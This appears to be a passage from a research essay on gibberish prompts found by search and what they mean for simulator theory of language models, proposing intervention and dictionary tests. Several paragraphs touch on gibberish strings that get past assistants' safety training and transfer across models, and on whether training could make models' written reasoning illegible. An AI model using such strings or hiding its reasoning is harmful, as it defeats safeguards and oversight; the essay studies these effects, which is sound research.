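*Causal Abstraction* (2023) provides the formal theory, in which a simple model with named variables represents what the network is hypothesized to be doing. Here the variables are the task and the subject. *PLOT* (2026) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of pairs for which the altered network gives the output the simple model predicts. If 80 of 100 swaps produce a poem on the new subject, the accuracy is 0.8.

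The experimenter should use only readable prompts to find where the network represents the subject, then apply the same swap to gibberish without adjusting it. Fitting the swap to gibberish might pick up a pattern that exists only in those strings. Readable paraphrases and shuffled English should go through the same swaps for comparison. If the message reading is right, gibberish should score close to the paraphrases, starting in the middle layers. If the conditioning reading is right, swaps should fail in the middle layers and work, if at all, only near the last layers, where the state mostly reflects the upcoming words. Success on strings that contain "stars" would also fit the degraded-text reading, so the test is most useful with strings that have passed test 4.

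Melamed and colleagues removed components of the internal state and compared provisional predictions at each layer, but they did not swap states. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) tried a related transplant, inserting a soft prompt's internal vectors into a second prompt that led the model to describe a task. The model often described the right task, such as sorting texts into positive and negative, and the descriptions were better for soft prompts that worked better. However, Kongsomjit and colleagues found that most choices of layers gave nonsense, and that the method never recovered a correct label on their own set of classification tasks. A failed transplant is therefore weak evidence that a prompt has no content.

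### 7. Learning a dictionary

If gibberish has a vocabulary, someone should be able to learn it from some strings and use it to predict the effects of others. An experimenter could collect many strings with their original requests, build a dictionary of what each token contributes, and use it to predict the requests behind held-out strings. The training and test strings should contain the same tokens in different combinations, as in a type of split described in *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (2024). A second dictionary, containing only the readable tokens, would serve as the control. If the message reading is right, the full dictionary should do much better than the control. If either of the other two readings is right, it should do little better, except perhaps at identifying the general topic.

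Existing collections are too small for this. Melamed and colleagues kept little more than a thousand strings for any of their open models. A thousand strings of 20 tokens contain 20,000 tokens, fewer than the number of entries in a 32,000-token vocabulary, so most unreadable tokens would appear once or not at all. Restricting the search to 500 unreadable tokens would make each one appear about 40 times.

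Kongsomjit and colleagues similarly trained a translator on thousands of soft prompts for classification tasks, and it recovered 80% of the category labels for tasks it had not seen. For a task with five musical instruments, it named all five but added a harp, a cello and a banjo. The translator started as a copy of the model that used the soft prompts, so it may have relied on that model's ability to interpret them. A simple table of tokens and their effects would be a stricter test, because a table has no such ability.

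Duan and colleagues found that training on some gibberish problems helped with new ones. This is the nearest result for gibberish prompts, but it doesn't show which tokens caused the improvement.

### Results that would leave the readings tied

If people can partly read the strings, success on any of these tests would not distinguish a private code from damaged English. That is a good reason to run test 4 first and use the strings that survive it in the other tests.

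Tests that succeed only in predicting the topic wouldn't separate the message reading from the conditioning reading. Suppose "bundcules" makes astronomy slightly more likely in every string that contains it. It would pass a lenient version of test 1 and get an entry in the dictionary, but a faint association learned from real text could have the same effect. Role reversal is a more decisive test because making astronomy, or the word "man", more likely doesn't specify who did what.

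Gibberish prompts that failed every test would support the conditioning reading only if the same search could find a deliberately planted code. Every prompt changes the probabilities of what comes next, so defenders of the conditioning reading would also have to say in advance which results it rules out. One such result would be pattern A with fragments that also reverse the roles in new sentences.

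## What each reading means for simulator theories

Simulator theory holds that a language model imitates the processes that produce text, and that the prompt determines which process it imitates. The theory got its name in 2022, in online writing about GPT-3. It distinguishes the simulator, which is the trained network together with the procedure for picking tokens, from the *simulacra*, the characters and other things that appear in the generated text. The simulator relates to a simulacrum much as the laws of physics relate to a person who obeys them, so a character's wrong answer need not be an error by the simulator.

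Gibberish prompts are a hard case for this theory, because hardly any process that produces text would write one.

### A prompt as evidence

According to simulator theory, a prompt to a base model is evidence about what kind of document is under way, not an instruction to someone. Requests often work anyway, because in many documents an answer follows a request. But Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe a request that didn't work. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a user's turn. Although Opus 4.6 is an assistant, it behaved much like a base model and continued the sentence as if it were part of a programming notebook's file, closing the brackets and adding details such as the version of Python.

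In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) built a small artificial world to show how a network can learn to infer who is writing. A third of the writers believe a set of statements A, a third believe another set, B, and a third believe everything in both. Each document lists ten statements that its writer believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 documents without author labels, then fitted a simple classifier to the network's internal state at the fifth token. The classifier identified the type of writer 98% of the time.

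This is about the best possible score if each token is one statement and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. An author who believes everything will, by chance, list five statements from a single set one time in 16, and will then look like an A or B author. Authors who believe everything write a third of the documents, so the highest possible score is 1 − 1/48, or 97.9%. The inferred author also affected what the network wrote. When Andreas set the network's internal state to the average for A authors, it produced A-type text 89% of the time.

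Real prompts are usually consistent with many possible writers. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a game of twenty questions in which the model claims to have thought of an object. If the player gives up, sees the answer and then regenerates it, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies, because it never settled on one. An experimenter could run a similar test on gibberish by having a model restate the request behind a string 100 times, starting afresh each time. The restatements should agree if the string contains a definite message and vary if it only narrows down the kind of document, although readable keywords could make them agree even without a definite message.

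### Why a fluent answer is puzzling

A prompt isn't puzzling just because it is new. Most prompts never occurred in training, but they combine familiar words, and a good predictor of language has to cope with new combinations. "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect" is a different matter. An ideal predictor would weigh each process that might have written it by how common the process is and how likely it is to write exactly this string, much as Xie and colleagues' predictor weighs hidden concepts. The figures here are invented:

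| Process | Share of documents | Probability of writing the string | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asking about astronomy | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-55}$ | $10^{-59}$ |
| A very careless typist asking about astronomy | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-50}$ | $10^{-56}$ |
| A faulty program that mixes up text | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-45}$ | $10^{-51}$ |

The product for the faulty program is 100,000 times the next highest, so the predictor would assign a 99.999% probability to the text being a corrupted file, and it should predict more fragments. If it instead treated the string as a forum post, it should predict a puzzled reply. A clear explanation of star formation would be surprising in either case.

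The puzzle is less severe than these figures suggest, because text copied from web pages often begins with menus or scraps of code, so a sudden change from junk to fluent prose is not unusual. The subject of that prose still has to come from somewhere, and "stars" is the obvious source. The training data of newer models may include research papers that print gibberish prompts next to the requests they replace, in which case such strings do occur, though rarely, in human writing, but this can't explain strings that a search has only just found.

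The format of a conversation with an assistant like Vicuna already indicates that a helpful reply comes next, so fluent English is likely whatever the user typed. But the format doesn't explain why Vicuna writes about star formation instead of asking the user to rephrase.

### The true distribution and the trained network

Gibberish prompts distinguish the strong version of simulator theory from the weak one. In the strong version, the network predicts text as if by conditioning the true distribution of documents on the prompt. In the weak version, the network has learned some rule for continuing text, and applying it repeatedly produces something that behaves like a simulated process.

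A network can come very close to the strong version on ordinary text and still depart from it completely on gibberish. Let $P$ be the true distribution and $Q$ the network's. The extra training loss that comes from mispredicting what follows a prompt is

$$\sum_{p} P(p)\, D\big(P(\cdot \mid p) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid p)\big),$$

where the sum runs over all prompts $p$ and $D$ is the KL divergence. With the invented figures in the table, the star-formation string has a probability of about $10^{-51}$. Even if the network's predictions after it were wrong by a divergence of 100, this would add only $10^{-49}$ to the loss, and training would never correct the error. Common kinds of damage, such as typing errors, are frequent enough for training to teach a network about them. For stranger strings, many networks could fit the training text equally well and disagree about what comes next. Early advocates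 of simulator theory acknowledged this possibility, comparing it to several sets of physical laws that agree on all the observations so far.

The strong version makes no prediction for text that no process could write. In Andreas's artificial world, a statement that no author believes has a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero. The network would still give probabilities for the next statement, because it computes an output for any input. Similarly, a forecasting program trained on weather records would print a forecast for a pressure map that no atmosphere could have, but we could learn only about the program from that forecast. Andreas describes a language model as a "smoothed version" of the distribution of text, so its response to gibberish depends on how training smoothed that distribution.

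On the conditioning reading, a gibberish prompt works because of how $Q$ happens to behave, whether or not any writer would produce such a string. Simulator theory can accommodate this only by giving up its strong version. The weak version still holds, since any program that picks tokens from predicted probabilities nearly satisfies it, but we can't use it to predict which process a given prompt will bring out. Readable prompts unrelated to the task, such as the one about an archivist, are compatible with the strong version because people do write about archivists.

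Marks and colleagues address the same problem for a related kind of gibberish, strings that get past an assistant's safety training. They doubt that the network models the assistant character as more willing to comply with a request just because it contains such a string, and they acknowledge that this appears in tension with their theory. Their explanation is that the strings exploit "bugs" in the network that distort its portrayal of the assistant, much as getting an author drunk might change how the characters in a story behave.

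They also point out that the search only has to produce the desired opening, because ordinary prediction then produces the rest of the reply. The same may be true of the star formation example. After "Stars form when", most writers would explain how stars form, whatever came before. Simulator theory would then fail for the first few tokens of the reply and hold for the rest. To check this, someone could measure how much of the divergence between a gibberish prompt and its original comes from those first tokens.

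Almost any failure of the theory could be blamed on a bug, which makes the explanation untestable unless the bugs are specific to one network. But such bugs can't fully explain why the Vicuna strings also worked on Gemini Pro and GPT-4. A well-chosen opening also can't explain how models answered questions about the numbers in gibberish arithmetic stories.

### A decoder beneath the characters

If the message reading is right, simulator theory is incomplete. No character in the training text understands "bundcules", so the ability to decode it would have to belong to the simulator, which could use that ability while imitating any character.

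The message reading would be compatible with what Shanahan and colleagues argue about agency, which is that the simulator has no beliefs or goals. When they write that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM", they are rejecting the idea that a misbehaving chatbot reveals a hidden entity with an agenda. A model could have a private vocabulary without having an agenda, just as a computer's processor has a machine code but no goals. The message reading would contradict the strong version of simulator theory, in which a prompt affects the output only as evidence about the process that wrote it.

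It is also unclear where the code would come from. A network doesn't need a code that nobody writes in order to predict human text. Training that rewards correct answers might produce one, and Marks and colleagues consider whether it could lead models to develop a private language in their written reasoning, but they are unsure what their theory predicts. If the network treats the reasoning as the assistant character's thoughts, the reasoning should stay legible. If the reasoning is only a computation that helps produce the character's reply, it need not stay legible. But base models respond to gibberish without such training, so a code in a base model would have to be a by-product of how the network represents ordinary language.

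Simulator theory also affects how much one can learn by asking an assistant what a string means. A response to *the void*, an essay about assistant characters, argues that an assistant should not think of itself as a next-token predictor, because the language model is the simulator and the assistant is only a simulacrum. If so, an assistant explains a gibberish prompt in character, and its explanation may not describe what the network did with the string. A correct translation would still be informative, since the content must have reached the character somehow, but a failed one would not rule out a code that the network uses and the character cannot describe.

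### A writer whose text was damaged

The degraded-text reading fits simulator theory most easily. The web is full of typing errors, scanning errors and bad machine translation, often followed by replies from people who understood the text anyway. To predict those replies, a network has to work out what the writer meant. On this reading, the fragment "of stars efect" is evidence of both what someone was trying to write and how badly they write.

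But networks also repair damage that no writer in their training data caused. Garg and Beck trained a small network only on clean number sequences, and it still got half its answers right when 40% of the numbers were wrong. After further training on moderately damaged sequences, it got half its answers right with 90% of the numbers wrong, and its accuracy on clean sequences did not measurably fall.

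The improvement came after damage became part of the training data, as one would expect if the network had learned to infer a damaged source. The earlier robustness needs another explanation, and may just be a side effect of combining evidence from many positions.

*Language Re-generation* (2026) finds a similar ability with sentences scrambled in ways that no human language allows. Models recovered partly reversed sentences most easily and failed on long sentences that were fully shuffled. The more a scramble separated words that belong together, the harder it was to undo. Few people write sentences partly backwards, so the models probably did not recognize a familiar kind of bad writer. The degraded-text reading of a gibberish prompt can therefore be right even if the network never infers a writer who would have produced it.

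### Base models and assistants

If a base model infers that the writer of a text is careless, it should continue the text carelessly. *Broken Tokens?* found this in base models given correctly spelled text that was split into single characters. A base model asked for a recipe began its reply "I aam glade tio hear". At best, about 32% of the words base models wrote were among the 10,000 most common English words. Assistants built from the same models did much better, and most of the improvement came from training on pairs of instructions and responses.

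Further experiments in the same study indicated that the deciding factor was putting the instruction and the response in separate turns. Simulator theory explains this naturally. A single document usually has one writer, whose bad spelling will probably continue, while a conversation has two participants, so the assistant need not spell like the user. This is good evidence for the theory, because the same odd input has different effects depending on who seems to be writing next.

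It also makes the gibberish prompts for base models look stranger, since Pythia continues them in fluent English. The search can explain this, because it keeps only strings that make the fluent target probable. The prompts that researchers have analyzed usually depend on a last token or punctuation mark that leads into the target. Most equally damaged strings may well make a base model write more nonsense, as simulator theory predicts, but the search discards them. To test this, someone could randomly damage ordinary requests until they were as improbable as the gibberish, then count how often base models continued with more nonsense.

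With an assistant, garbled input may count as a user's bad typing, which would make the fluent reply unremarkable. But assistant training doesn't seem to make models better at reading bad typing. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that assistants scored higher overall than their base models but often lost at least as much accuracy to typing errors. On school mathematics problems in several languages, the Gemma assistants' scores fell from around 48 to 33 when the typo rate was 40%. Assistant training may therefore change how a model replies to damaged text more than how well the model understands it. This would fit Melamed and colleagues' result that gibberish equivalents were not consistently easier to find for assistants than for base models.

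Assistants are also a poorer test than base models of whether a prompt selects among possible writers. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), which compares matched base and assistant models at simulating people's opinions, cites several studies that found a "persona collapse" in assistants, where they gave much the same output whichever identity the prompt assigned. If an assistant responds in one voice to almost everything, its response to gibberish reveals little about how prompts select a voice.

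### Critics of the theory

Critics of simulator theory object that predicting a text can require something different from imitating its writer. Suppose a web page gives the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer only had to multiply, but a network that predicts the primes has to factor the product, which is much harder. On this view, a network learns whatever methods reduce its prediction errors, and many of these methods don't correspond to anything a writer did. Defenders reply that the theory describes how the generated text behaves, and they don't claim that the network reconstructs the writer's thoughts.

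Research on individual tokens supports the critics' account of what goes on inside the network. In Rakotonirina and colleagues' prompts for Pythia, the last token typically formed a common pair with the first word of the continuation. A network can learn such a pair without representing a writer. The finding doesn't refute the defenders' more modest claim, but it counts against explaining every effect of a prompt by an inferred author.

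A comment in the online discussion of *the persona selection model* suggests an intermediate possibility: a model has "author simulator" circuitry that can imitate any author, and other circuitry selects which one to imitate. Gibberish could then affect the choice of author even if no author would have written it. Researchers could test this with an approach based on Andreas's method. They would train a classifier to identify the kind of writer from a base model's internal states on ordinary text, then apply it to gibberish prompts. If the classifier detected the same kind of writer for a gibberish prompt as for its readable original, the string would be selecting an author. If it detected no consistent writer and the model still gave the right continuation, the string would be working in some other way. Researchers would also need to run the classifier on damaged English and random tokens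 for comparison.

Much of the recent debate is about whether the simulator has goals of its own, and gibberish prompts have little bearing on that. Marks and colleagues describe views ranging from the network as a neutral engine, like an operating system that runs the assistant character, to the network as an alien agent that plays the assistant for its own reasons. In between, a simple mechanism chooses which character to present. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a sceptical reply, says the list feels a bit like "free-association". A string could disrupt the network's predictions under any of these views.

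Other experiments are more relevant to that question. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model prefers and a harmful one. In 88% of the model's continuations, the coin landed on the side that led to the preferred task, and in 1% it landed on the other side. Across many versions, the base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. Assistant training had evidently introduced a preference that affected predictions even in the user's turn. A gibberish prompt can't reveal a preference this way, because whoever ran the search chose the output in advance.
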